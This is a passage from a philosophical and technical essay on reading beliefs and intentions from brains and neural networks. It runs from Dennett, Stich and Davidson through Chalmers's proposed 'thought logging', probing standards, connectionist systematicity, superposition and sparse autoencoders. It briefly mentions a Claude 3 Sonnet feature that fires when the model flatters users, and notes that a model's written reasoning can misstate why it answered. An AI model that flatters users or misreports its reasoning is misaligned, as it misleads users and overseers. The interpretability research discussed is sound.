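In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Daniel Dennett asked whether scientists could ever read someone's beliefs from their brain. He imagined Sam, an art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may think they are good, or he may know they are bad and be helping his son out of love. In either case he will praise them until he dies, so his behaviour can't show which he believes. His brain might, if it stores beliefs as sentences in some code that a scientist could learn to read.

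Anyone who can read such a code should also be able to write in it. Dennett therefore imagined a scientist who rewires the brain of Tom, an only child, to add the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

Tom may be baffled and take back what he said. In that case the surgery made him produce a sentence, but the conviction disappeared as soon as he thought about it. Or he may insist that he is an only child and also has an older brother. Dennett wouldn't call this a belief either, because the surgery has damaged Tom's ability to reason about the subject. Another essay in *Brainstorms* (1981), where Dennett reprinted the paper, adds a version in which Tom gives his brother's name and tells stories about growing up with him. Tom now does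 believe he has a brother, but the surgeon has had to insert many beliefs and delete others.

The philosopher Joan Straumanis told Dennett of experimental evidence that a patient might unconsciously make up the supporting beliefs. Dennett used this idea in a later video, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, where the patient says after the surgeon's insertion that the brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. A small local change could therefore produce a belief after all, provided that the patient's mind supplies the other beliefs needed to support it.

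Chalmers describes a similar experiment on a language model. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a middle layer of GPT-J, an open language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change had spread to related answers. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit produced some of the expected answers but not others, a mixed result that Dennett's stories leave out. Asking only where the tower is couldn't have revealed this.

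### Mrs T and Davidson's network of beliefs

Dennett's example adds a belief without the related beliefs that usually accompany it. Stephen Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, described someone who seemed to have kept a belief after losing the related ones. Mrs T, who had worked for Stich's family, was a young woman when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was, what dying was, or whether she had died herself. When Stich asked again what had happened to McKinley, she again said that he was assassinated.

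Stich simplified the case to test a theory that identifies a belief by how it would interact with other beliefs. He supposed that beliefs are sentences on a tiny screen in the head, and that Mrs T's illness erased nearly all of them but left her reasoning intact. The sentence "McKinley was assassinated" remains, and if someone restored the missing sentences, it would interact with them as it used to. The theory therefore implies that she still believes McKinley was assassinated. Almost everyone Stich asked said that she didn't.

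Donald Davidson's view of belief explains their answer. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he asked whether a dog that barks up an oak tree after a cat has disappeared believes that the cat went up that oak. Davidson thought that a creature could have beliefs about trees only if it had many general beliefs about them, for instance that they grow, need water, or have leaves or needles. He didn't think there was a fixed list, but without many such beliefs, nothing would make a particular belief be about trees rather than something else. By the same reasoning, nothing in Mrs T's remaining memories makes her sentence one about assassination.

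Intuition gives no clear threshold for how much background a belief needs. Stich's son could say "E = mc²" at the age of eight. Stich was strongly inclined to think that this belief was very different from the one his son might express with the same words after years of studying physics. In other cases, people Stich asked felt that two beliefs were the same in one way and different in another. He also warned that such judgements change with how one asks the question.

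People seem able to share a belief despite very large differences in background. Suppose someone tells Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and a person with normal sight and hearing that there is a cat in the next room. We would naturally say that both come to believe the same thing, even though far fewer experiences could have led Keller to that belief. Davidson's claim that having one belief requires having many others is therefore easier to defend than the holist claim that every connection a belief has helps determine its content.

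### Does a belief have a location?

Stich's version of Mrs T's case assumes that her sentence has a place on the screen, so the case can't show that a single belief has no particular location. She loses the background that made the sentence a belief. Similarly, a banknote has value only because shops and a central bank accept it, but it is still in somebody's wallet. On an uninhabited island, the same piece of paper would buy nothing.

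Dennett, too, drew a limited conclusion from Tom's case. He wrote that it showed only that the scientist would have to wire in many other beliefs that fitted with the first, not that wiring in a belief was impossible. Each belief might still have its own location.

His stronger argument is that the brain can't store everything a person believes as sentences. People believe that New York is not on the moon, that salt is not green, that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and so on without end. The brain might store a core of perhaps a hundred thousand sentences and deduce the rest. But deduction requires knowledge of which sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If the brain stores that knowledge as sentences too, it needs another deductive mechanism to use them, and so on forever. At some point, the brain must work without consulting a stored sentence.

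This shows that some beliefs, though not necessarily all, have no stored item of their own. Similarly, when a language model answers a question that nobody has asked before, it may work out the answer instead of finding it at some location in its weights. Networks that store many facts in the same set of weights pose a different challenge. In 1990, Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon argued, in Stich's later summary, that certain models of this kind are incompatible with the common-sense idea of belief.

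The cases of Tom and Mrs T also have different implications for moving an activation and for reading it. A model that receives a copied activation still has the weights that connect assassination with death, so the copied state loses much less than Mrs T's sentence did. It loses only what the source text had established, such as who was speaking or what had already happened. But an outside reader who sees only the activation is like someone who sees only one line of Mrs T's screen, a line that is the same before and after her illness.

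### Chalmers's proposal for a log of attitudes

Chalmers is more optimistic than Dennett about finding out what a system believes, partly because researchers can inspect every number in an artificial network. He distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. Someone just now concluding that France has won more medals than Australia has an occurrent attitude, which Chalmers prefers to call a judgement. He suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones.

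If this is right, one activation could at most show what a model is judging at one moment. To find out what the model believes in the dispositional sense, a researcher would need to know which judgements its weights would produce in other circumstances. Dennett had made a related point about people. He found inner sentences more plausible for judgements than for beliefs, because people make judgements one at a time and in definite words. But if Sam's last thought is that he fathered a great artist, he may be deceiving himself, so even a perfect reading of that thought might not show what he believes.

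Chalmers's central proposal is thought logging. A logging system would take in the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its environment, and produce a running list of the network's attitudes. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning the game, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Chalmers therefore suggests limiting the log to active attitudes, to the most important ones, or to those that answer a particular query.

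Dennett's and Davidson's arguments don't rule out such a log. Chalmers takes his model from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined using every physical fact about a man called Karl to work out what he believes, desires and means. The evidence would be all of these facts, not one state in Karl's head. Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture isn't built around them, so a line in the log could be correct even if no single vector corresponds to it. He treats information about the mechanisms responsible for the attitudes as an optional extension of the log.

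No existing method comes close to this, and most of them don't identify the attitude at all. Feng and colleagues (2024) built probes that find the names and countries in a text and match them to produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The probes recover content, but only for a narrow set of propositions, and Chalmers doesn't see how to extend probing from belief-like states to goals. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation with a few active units from a very large set. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one such unit is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering them.

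Models that reason in writing before they answer already produce something that looks like a log, including goals and degrees of confidence. But the written reasoning can be wrong about why the model gave an answer, and it may leave out important attitudes. Chalmers expected the project to take decades.

He also considers models whose answer to a question changes with the wording of the prompt. He suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. An activation could then accurately indicate a judgement in one context without reliably predicting what the model will say in the next.

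### Four standards for belief-like representations

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. They first explain why they don't rely on behaviour alone. Economists can encourage people to report their true degree of confidence by paying them according to a scoring rule. Suppose someone reports confidence $x$ in a claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. If their real confidence is $p$, the payment they should expect is

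$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $x$, and it is smallest when $x = p$, so an honest report pays the most. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but researchers still have far better access to a model's internal states than to a person's.

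Their four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation is accurate if it usually marks true statements as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects the model can be expected to know about. Coherence concerns how its verdicts fit together. If $c(p)$ is the confidence it assigns to $p$, then

$$c(\text{not } p) = 1 - c(p), \qquad c(p) \le c(q) \ \text{ whenever } p \text{ entails } q.$$

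Mrs T shows why the second condition is useful. She was sure that McKinley had been assassinated, which entails that he died, but she had no idea whether he was dead. She didn't contradict herself, though, because she never claimed that he was alive.

The standard of use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Dennett mentions a signal that fails this requirement. Nerve activity in locusts carries accurate information about the position of their wings, so a probe on those nerves would have read the position accurately, but the insects flew just as well when researchers replaced the signal with random input.

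Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. It is a demand about contexts, and no amount of testing within a single subject can establish it. To see why, ignore everything else in an activation and suppose that a statement about subject $d$ adds the vector $s\,v_d$, where $s$ is 1 if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false. A probe that has learned the direction $v_{\text{cities}}$ from statements about cities gives a statement about arithmetic the score

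$$v_{\text{cities}} \cdot (s\,v_{\text{arithmetic}}) = s\,(v_{\text{cities}} \cdot v_{\text{arithmetic}}).$$

If both vectors have length one and point the same way, the score is $s$ and the probe works. If they are perpendicular, the score is always zero, so the probe's output doesn't separate true statements from false ones. If they point in opposite directions, the probe labels every true statement false. In all three cases, the probe could have labeled every statement about cities correctly.

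A researcher could train a separate probe for each subject, and each might be perfectly accurate, but to interpret an activation, one would first need to know which subject it was about. Dennett anticipated this proposal, arguing that if every representation in the brain were written in a different language, that would be a roundabout way of saying that there was no brain writing.

Uniformity alone doesn't show that later parts of the network treat the direction the same way everywhere, so a researcher who wants to show that content is portable also has to test use in several contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, which fits models that represent truth uniformly in plain statements but differently in negated ones.

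The standards should also include tests that separate belief from supposition. In ordinary factual text, what the model believes and what the text presents as true are usually the same, so one direction could track either. A researcher could use a prompt such as "Suppose that Paris is in Italy" and check whether the state for "Paris is in France" changes. If the state represents belief, it should stay the same while the model reasons from the supposition. If it represents what the text presents as true, it should change, and change back when the supposition ends.

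### What it takes to intend something

An intention depends on context even more than a belief does, because much of what makes it an intention happens later. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are not just combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to play basketball this afternoon may have a competing desire to finish a paper. Once they intend to play basketball, the matter is settled, and they normally stop weighing it up. The intention tends to persist unless something important changes. It also shapes their other plans, since they need to work out how to get to the court and can't consistently plan to be in the library at the same time.

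Bratman used two bomber pilots to show how an intention differs from an expectation. Both plan to bomb a munitions factory, and both know that the bombs will kill children in a school next door. One wants the deaths because they will frighten the enemy into surrender, while the other wants only to destroy the factory. Suppose each considers a useful troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school. The pilot who intends the deaths has a reason to reject it that the other lacks, because the evacuation would ruin the plan. Both represent the same proposition about the children and are confident that it will come true, but only one intends it.

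Suppose a language model is tidying up a software project, and an activation represents the proposition that the error log will disappear. The model may intend to delete the log, expect its disappearance as a side effect, or be considering the deletion before rejecting it. Bratman's account suggests that if the model intends the deletion, minor new considerations should no longer change its choice, although a major one still could. The choice should also persist after the model has worked on something else for a while. The model should avoid steps that would preserve the log, and if its first attempt to delete it fails, it should look for another way, whereas a model that only expects the log to disappear has no reason to do so.

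Consistent behaviour isn't enough, because a model can reach the same choice repeatedly without having committed itself to anything. At each new token, the prompt is still available to attention, and the same reasons may lead to the same result. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could use a choice in which the reasons are equally balanced. Imagine that a model is planning a drive around an island and has no reason to prefer going clockwise. If it chose afresh and at random at each of five later stages, the probability that all five would match its first choice would be

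$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03.$$

Suppose that over many runs the model goes clockwise about half the time, and never changes direction within a run. Then something must be carrying the choice forward, but it needn't be an activation that represents an intention. If the model has already written "clockwise", it may just be following its own text, in which case the written plan plays the role that Bratman assigns to intentions.

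To connect the choice to an internal state, the researcher would have to intervene before the model writes the direction. They could copy the state from a clockwise run into an anticlockwise one and see whether all the later stages reverse. They would also need to close a road on the new route. A model that had only been pushed toward certain words might produce an impossible itinerary, whereas one with a clockwise plan should detour and continue clockwise.

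A single activation can't show any of this. It can still be good evidence of an intention if earlier experiments have linked activations of that type to the whole pattern. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose an illness from one blood test because others have followed many patients over time. But the diagnosis becomes less reliable the more this patient differs from those, and a researcher who relies on an activation in a new kind of task has to show that the earlier link still holds there.

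## Distributed representations: theory and small networks

In the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers argued about whether neural networks represent the same thing in the same way in different contexts. Their networks were tiny and some of their examples were imaginary. Researchers now ask the same questions about language models, and can measure some of what earlier writers had to imagine.

### Local and distributed codes

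The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit, so that one unit stands for chimpanzees and another for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

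NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, used both local and distributed codes. Smolensky (1990) uses it as an illustration in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. NETtalk's input code was local, with a separate group of units for each of seven letter positions and one unit per letter in each group. Its output code was distributed. For the vowel in "we", the units for features such as "front" and "tensed" were on, while those for "nasal" and "stop" were off. Someone who saw only that the "front" unit was on couldn't tell which sound the output represented, because other sounds have that feature too.

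Distributed codes have the advantage of generalising automatically. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern change. The gorilla pattern contains many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. The drawback is that each connection helps to store many patterns. Hinton and colleagues accept that nobody can point to where such a network keeps a particular memory. A pattern doesn't exist anywhere while it is inactive, and the connections only allow the network to recreate it.

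### Coffee with and without the cup

At a conference in 1984, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a way to find the part of a distributed pattern that represents coffee. One takes the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried this on an imaginary network whose units stood for simple features. Smolensky (1988) then asked why one should start with a cup instead of a can or a tree. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, spelled out what the other subtractions would leave. With shortened lists of features, the results are:

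| Scene | Features with coffee | Features without coffee | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | upright container with a handle, hot liquid, brown liquid touching porcelain, burnt smell | upright container with a handle | hot liquid, brown liquid touching porcelain, burnt smell |
| Can | metal cylinder, granules stacked in a cylinder, burnt smell | metal cylinder | granules stacked in a cylinder, burnt smell |
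| Tree | trunk and leaves, brown beans hanging in the air | trunk and leaves | brown beans hanging in the air |

If each feature has a unit that is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't, the remainders are vectors. A common way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cup remainder has three active units, the can remainder has two, and they share only the burnt smell:

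$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.41.$$

The tree remainder shares nothing with the other two, so its cosine with each is 0. A man with coffee is an even stranger case, because subtracting the man leaves the cup as well as the coffee.

Smolensky concluded that a distributed network has no single vector for coffee, only a family of similar vectors. In the phrase "cup with coffee", the context of the word "coffee" is the words around it, but in the network the context is part of the coffee vector itself. For example, the vector can include the feature "brown liquid touching porcelain", which belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup alone. He thought the coffee vectors would be similar enough for later processing to treat them in much the same way.

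Lormand denied that the example involved any dependence on context. If one unit means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt smell", the two together should mean a hot liquid with a burnt smell, wherever they occur. The cup remainder is then a stable description of a hot brown liquid, which Smolensky mislabelled as coffee. The imagined network wouldn't apply that description to a cup of dry coffee beans. To represent coffee, it would need another state that marks the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, and Lormand saw no reason for that state to vary with context.

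Lormand has a point about the lists above, because nothing connects the cup remainder with the tree remainder. But Smolensky said real networks would use much finer features, and he expected their coffee vectors to have a lot in common. How much they share has to be measured in each network. If researchers find that a concept's vector differs between two contexts, its content may have changed, or they may have given one name to two things that the network represents separately.

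### Parts that keep their meaning

Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts. A thinker who has the parts "Mary", "loves" and "John" and a way of combining them can build both thoughts.

This explanation works only if the parts keep their content when they change places. If "John" meant one thing in the first thought and something unrelated in the second, being able to think the first would not help with thinking the second. The essay *all the mental must be classical* identifies the idea that a part's meaning is largely independent of its context as one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's basic assumptions. By contrast, a network that uses a single unit for each whole thought could have a unit for "Mary loves John"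 without having one for "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks could at best be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

Smolensky's coffee vectors didn't satisfy this demand. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that they weren't constituents. Chalmers (1993) sums up their requirement in *Connectionism and compositionality*: A is a constituent of B only if A's meaning is part of B's meaning and A itself is present as a part whenever B occurs. The word "coffee" is present in both "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", but the coffee vector left after subtracting the cup isn't present in the pattern for a can with coffee. It therefore can't explain why a system that represents one can also represent the other.

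Smolensky's more formal answer was a code in which parts keep their content exactly, even though no group of units contains them. A structure has roles, such as the one who loves (the agent) and the one who is loved (the patient), and something fills each role. Let $f_i$ be the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The tensor product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is the table of numbers that results from multiplying every entry of $f_i$ by every entry of $r_i$. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

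$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

Suppose that Mary is $(3, 1)$ and John is $(1, 2)$. The agent role is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the patient role is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Leaving out the verb, "Mary loves John" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 2.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 1.6 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 1.8 \\ 2.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither Mary's vector nor John's appears anywhere in the final table. But to find out who does the loving, one multiplies the table by the agent role:

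$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 1.8 \\ 2.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.56 + 1.44 \\ 1.32 - 0.32 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is exactly the vector for Mary, because the two role vectors have length one and are perpendicular, so John's contribution cancels out. "John loves Mary" produces a different table, with rows $(3, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$. If the network had added the two fillers without their roles, both sentences would have given $(4, 3)$.

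The example also shows that a cosine can be misleading. As agent, Mary contributes the four numbers 1.8, 2.4, 0.6 and 0.8. As patient, she would contribute 2.4, −1.8, 0.8 and −0.6. A reader who has the right role vector can multiply either list by it and recover $(3, 1)$. But the cosine between the two lists is exactly 0, as it was between the coffee in the cup and the coffee on the tree, so a reader without the role vectors who compared the lists directly would wrongly conclude that Mary's two appearances had nothing in common.

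### Working on the whole pattern

Fodor and McLaughlin objected to tensor products. Mary's vector can be calculated from the table but isn't part of it, and they argued that a part that isn't there can't cause anything. In their view, a network could respond to a sentence's structure only if the sentence's parts were explicitly present.

Chalmers tested this claim with a simulation. He trained one network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units, and to expand the patterns back into sentences. With five words available for each slot, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He then trained a second network on 75 pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive counterpart. For each of the other 50 active sentences, it produced a pattern that expanded into the correct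 passive sentence, and the reverse transformation worked equally well. The second network never had to extract "John" or "Michael" from the pattern.

This is a direct but narrow counterexample to the claim that processing must begin by taking a sentence apart, since the first network had trained on all 250 sentences and every sentence had one of two forms. The result doesn't show that the second network could have handled John in a new kind of sentence. It also leaves open what counts as using a pattern. Lormand had argued that a system could store "there is a cup with coffee and white sugar" as an undivided pattern, but would have to regenerate separate symbols for the cup and its contents before it could plan breakfast. Turning an active sentence into a passive one is easier than planning breakfast, because the meaning hardly changes.

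Chalmers also found a flaw in the logic of Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. They agreed that networks can implement symbol systems, and those networks are systematic. But their argument against networks makes no exception for them, so if it worked, it would rule them out too. He traced the mistake to the assumption that a network must tie each concept to its own set of units. In a distributed code, a concept's representation can move to different units, or vary within the same set, depending on what the concept combines with. Chalmers held that this variation with context allows a network to represent structure.

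Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that systematicity seems to be a law of human thought, whereas a network's designer could just as easily connect "Mary loves John" with some unrelated thought as with "John loves Mary". Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thought the relevant question was whether a system would still become systematic if it developed in different surroundings, and he admitted that nobody could yet say whether the networks in question would.

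Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that it was still generally unclear whether the proposed networks answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still argued that Smolensky's solution failed. More recently, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in a talk at the Australian National University that modern networks can combine familiar elements in new ways, much as people do, although their architecture has no built-in symbols or rules.

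### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's 1990 argument about common-sense belief rests on a comparison of two small networks. We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate causes, so that someone may have two reasons for going to the office and act on only one of them. They argued that in some networks it makes no sense to ask which stored belief was at work.

They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions. The output had to be close to 1 for true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and close to 0 for false ones. Then they trained a second network of the same size on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, whereas if a belief were a separate item, the second network should have had something extra that corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded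 that no distinct part of either network stored any one proposition, and that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Simple arithmetic shows how adding one sentence can change every weight. Let three sentences be the inputs $p_1 = (1,1,0)$, $p_2 = (1,0,1)$ and $p_3 = (0,1,1)$, and let the output be $w \cdot p$. The first sentence is true, so its output should be 1, and the second is false, so its output should be 0. Gradual training that starts with all weights at zero gives

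$$w = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

If the third sentence is also true and we train on all three, the weights become $w' = (0, 1, 0)$. All three have changed, and no single weight stores the third sentence. But consider the difference between the two sets of weights, $d = w' - w = (-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$:

$$d \cdot p_1 = 0, \qquad d \cdot p_2 = 0, \qquad d \cdot p_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

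Adding $d$ changes every weight, but it raises only the output for the third sentence, from one third to 1, and leaves the other two outputs unchanged. In networks with hidden units, the effect may not be confined to one sentence, and the networks of Ramsey, Stich and Garon had four hidden units. Even so, a difference in every weight isn't enough to show that a network has no separable beliefs.

Other replies looked for structure in the activations instead of the weights. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed out that the developers of NETtalk had grouped its hidden activations by similarity. The activations for vowels formed one large group and those for consonants another. When the developers trained NETtalk again from different random weights, the final weights were different but the grouping was nearly the same. The networks with 16 and 17 propositions might likewise organise their activations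 in the same way, even though their weights look unrelated.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated an appeal to activations and objected that activations are too short-lived to be stored beliefs. Activations could still be momentary judgements. The grouping of NETtalk's hidden activations into vowels and consonants also doesn't show that the network uses this distinction. To test that, someone would have to change a hidden activation from one group to the other and see whether the pronunciation changes.

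### More features than dimensions

In the example with Mary and John, the role vectors have two dimensions, so at most two roles can be perpendicular. Suppose we add a third role, $(1, 0)$, with its own filler $f_3$. Its dot product with the agent role is 0.6, so multiplying the table by the agent role now gives Mary's vector plus $0.6 f_3$. The answer to "who loves?" now includes part of another filler in the sentence.

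Trained networks often work despite some contamination of this sort. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. The networks kept only the two most important features when many were active at once, but kept all five when features were rarely active, in directions that pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions.

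Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. If a feature is absent but the features on both sides of it are active at strength 1, the measurement gives 0.62. A feature present at moderate strength could give the same number, so interpreting it requires knowing something about which other features are active. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

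Sparse autoencoders, such as the one that found the flattery unit in Claude 3 Sonnet, are supposed to undo superposition. They approximate each activation $h$ as

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are learned directions, usually many more than $h$ has dimensions, and training penalises the autoencoder for using many non-zero $a_j$ at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that make a given $a_j$ large and give the direction a name. The name suggests that the direction has the same meaning wherever it appears.

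### Features of the data and features of the model

In 2025 a group of interpretability researchers argued that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to produce features of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses. One of their examples is a model that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and processes them independently. If the pairs in the data happen to lie on a complicated curve, the activations will also contain that curve. A researcher might find the curve and think it is important, although no computation in the model depends on it.

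Their example with coloured shapes concerns a subtler error. Suppose a layer represents a red square, blue square, red circle or blue circle with four numbers, which stand for red, blue, square and circle. A blue square is then $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. Suppose also the next layer computes colour with the weights $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, which give 1 for anything red and −1 for anything blue, and computes shape separately with $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. This model uses colour and shape as its features.

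A sparse autoencoder with four directions can describe these activations in two ways. If its directions are red, blue, square and circle, two of them are active for every object. If it has one direction for each complete object, only one is active. Training for sparsity therefore favors the second description. This is also true if the penalty depends on the total strength of the active directions. With directions of length one, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ for the first description and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the second. The autoencoder therefore has a feature for blue squares, although nothing later in the model responds to blue squares as such.

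A second model could have the same four activations but a different next layer, with one unit per object. Its unit for blue squares computes $\max(0, \text{blue} + \text{square} - 1)$. The autoencoder's description is right for this model. Since the activations are identical in the two models, no analysis of the activations alone could tell the models apart. A researcher could do so by creating an activation that contains blue but no shape, $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The first model still computes −1 for the colour, while every object unit in the second stays at 0. "Blue" therefore keeps its effect without a shape in the first model but not in the second, though this test puts both models in a state that none of the four objects produces.

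One of several objections readers raised in the discussion that followed was that both descriptions are translations into human terms, and the autoencoder's is harmless as long as someone traces its effects. In the first model, "red square" and "red circle" both push the colour reading toward red, so a researcher who compares their effects can work out that the model responds to red. One of the original group replied that the same defence would apply to the raw neurons, which describe the layer without loss. The decomposition was supposed to reveal which combinations the model uses.

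Another suggestion was to change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This can expose features that have no effect, like the curve in the data. It is less useful for the coloured shapes, because adding the "blue square" direction moves the first model's colour reading toward blue and its shape reading toward square, as the label predicts. The label would pass the test even though it is wrong about how the model divides up colour and shape.

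A third reader doubted that studying the weights could replace studying activations. Someone who understood every weight of a classifier that separates A from B might still not know whether it is safe if they didn't know what A and B were. This is close to the philosophical view that a state's content depends partly on its causes outside the system. The researchers didn't regard their own argument as decisive. They recommended adding information from later layers, gradients or weights, and doubted that any existing method handled all of their examples.

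### Adding a cell to a grid

The coffee subtraction has a close counterpart in a current network. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, studied DINOv3, a large vision model that learned from images without labels. They showed it grids of coloured cells in the style of ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and recorded the vector with which it summarises an entire image. If $E(C)$ is the vector for a grid with cells $C$, the effect of adding a cell $a$ is

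$$\Delta(a; C) = E(C \cup \{a\}) - E(C),$$

and its effect on an empty grid is

$$A(a) = E(\{a\}) - E(\varnothing).$$

If adding a particular cell always had the same effect on the vector, $\Delta$ and $A$ would be equal. At layer 17, with five cells already on the grid, they were nearly perpendicular when those five cells had the same colour as the new one (average cosine 0.044), but not when they had a different colour (average cosine 0.610). A plausible explanation is that the first blue cell introduces blue to the grid, while a sixth does not.

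Despite the low cosine, $\Delta$ still contained information about the new cell. A linear decoder could identify from $\Delta$ which of nine positions the cell occupied with 97.8 percent accuracy, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. Haim and McNamee tested the decoder on arrangements it hadn't been trained on, so it must have used something that different crowded grids have in common. However, all of these grids had five other cells, and nobody trained the decoder on an empty grid and tested it on a crowded one. As with Mary's two roles, a suitable readout can extract the same information from vectors that point in very different directions. The decoder's accuracy doesn't show whether DINOv3 itself uses the position in the same way on empty and crowded grids.

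The effects of other changes to the grids also depended on context. Moving a cell and recolouring it each produce a difference vector. The sum of these vectors predicted the effect of making both changes almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.998, when the vectors came from the grid where both changes were made, which had five other cells. When the vectors came from an empty grid instead, the cosine fell to 0.646.

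Results were more encouraging for complete puzzles. Each ARC task has a hidden rule for turning an input grid into an output grid, and Haim and McNamee subtracted the input's vector from the output's. The difference from a single pair identified the right task among 794 in 87.2 percent of cases, compared with 43.9 percent for differences between the raw pixels. They also averaged the differences over a task's examples, which gives something like the function vectors researchers have extracted from language models. They then trained a second network to solve new puzzles from this average and the input grid. On unfamiliar tasks, it got 70.2 percent of the cells right with the correct vector and 40.1 percent with a vector from another task. Copying the input would have got 54.5 percent right. The second network receives the new grid along with the vector, so it can learn to apply one rule differently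 to different grids, which adding a fixed vector can't do.

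## Recording and reactivating neurons in different contexts

Smolensky expected a network's pattern for coffee to depend on whether the coffee was in a cup or a can. Neuroscientists can look for similar effects in brains by recording the same neuron while a person encounters the same thing in different settings. In animals, they can also switch neurons on while the animal is in a different place from the one that first activated them, which is closer to transplanting the activity into a new context.

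### Recording single neurons in people

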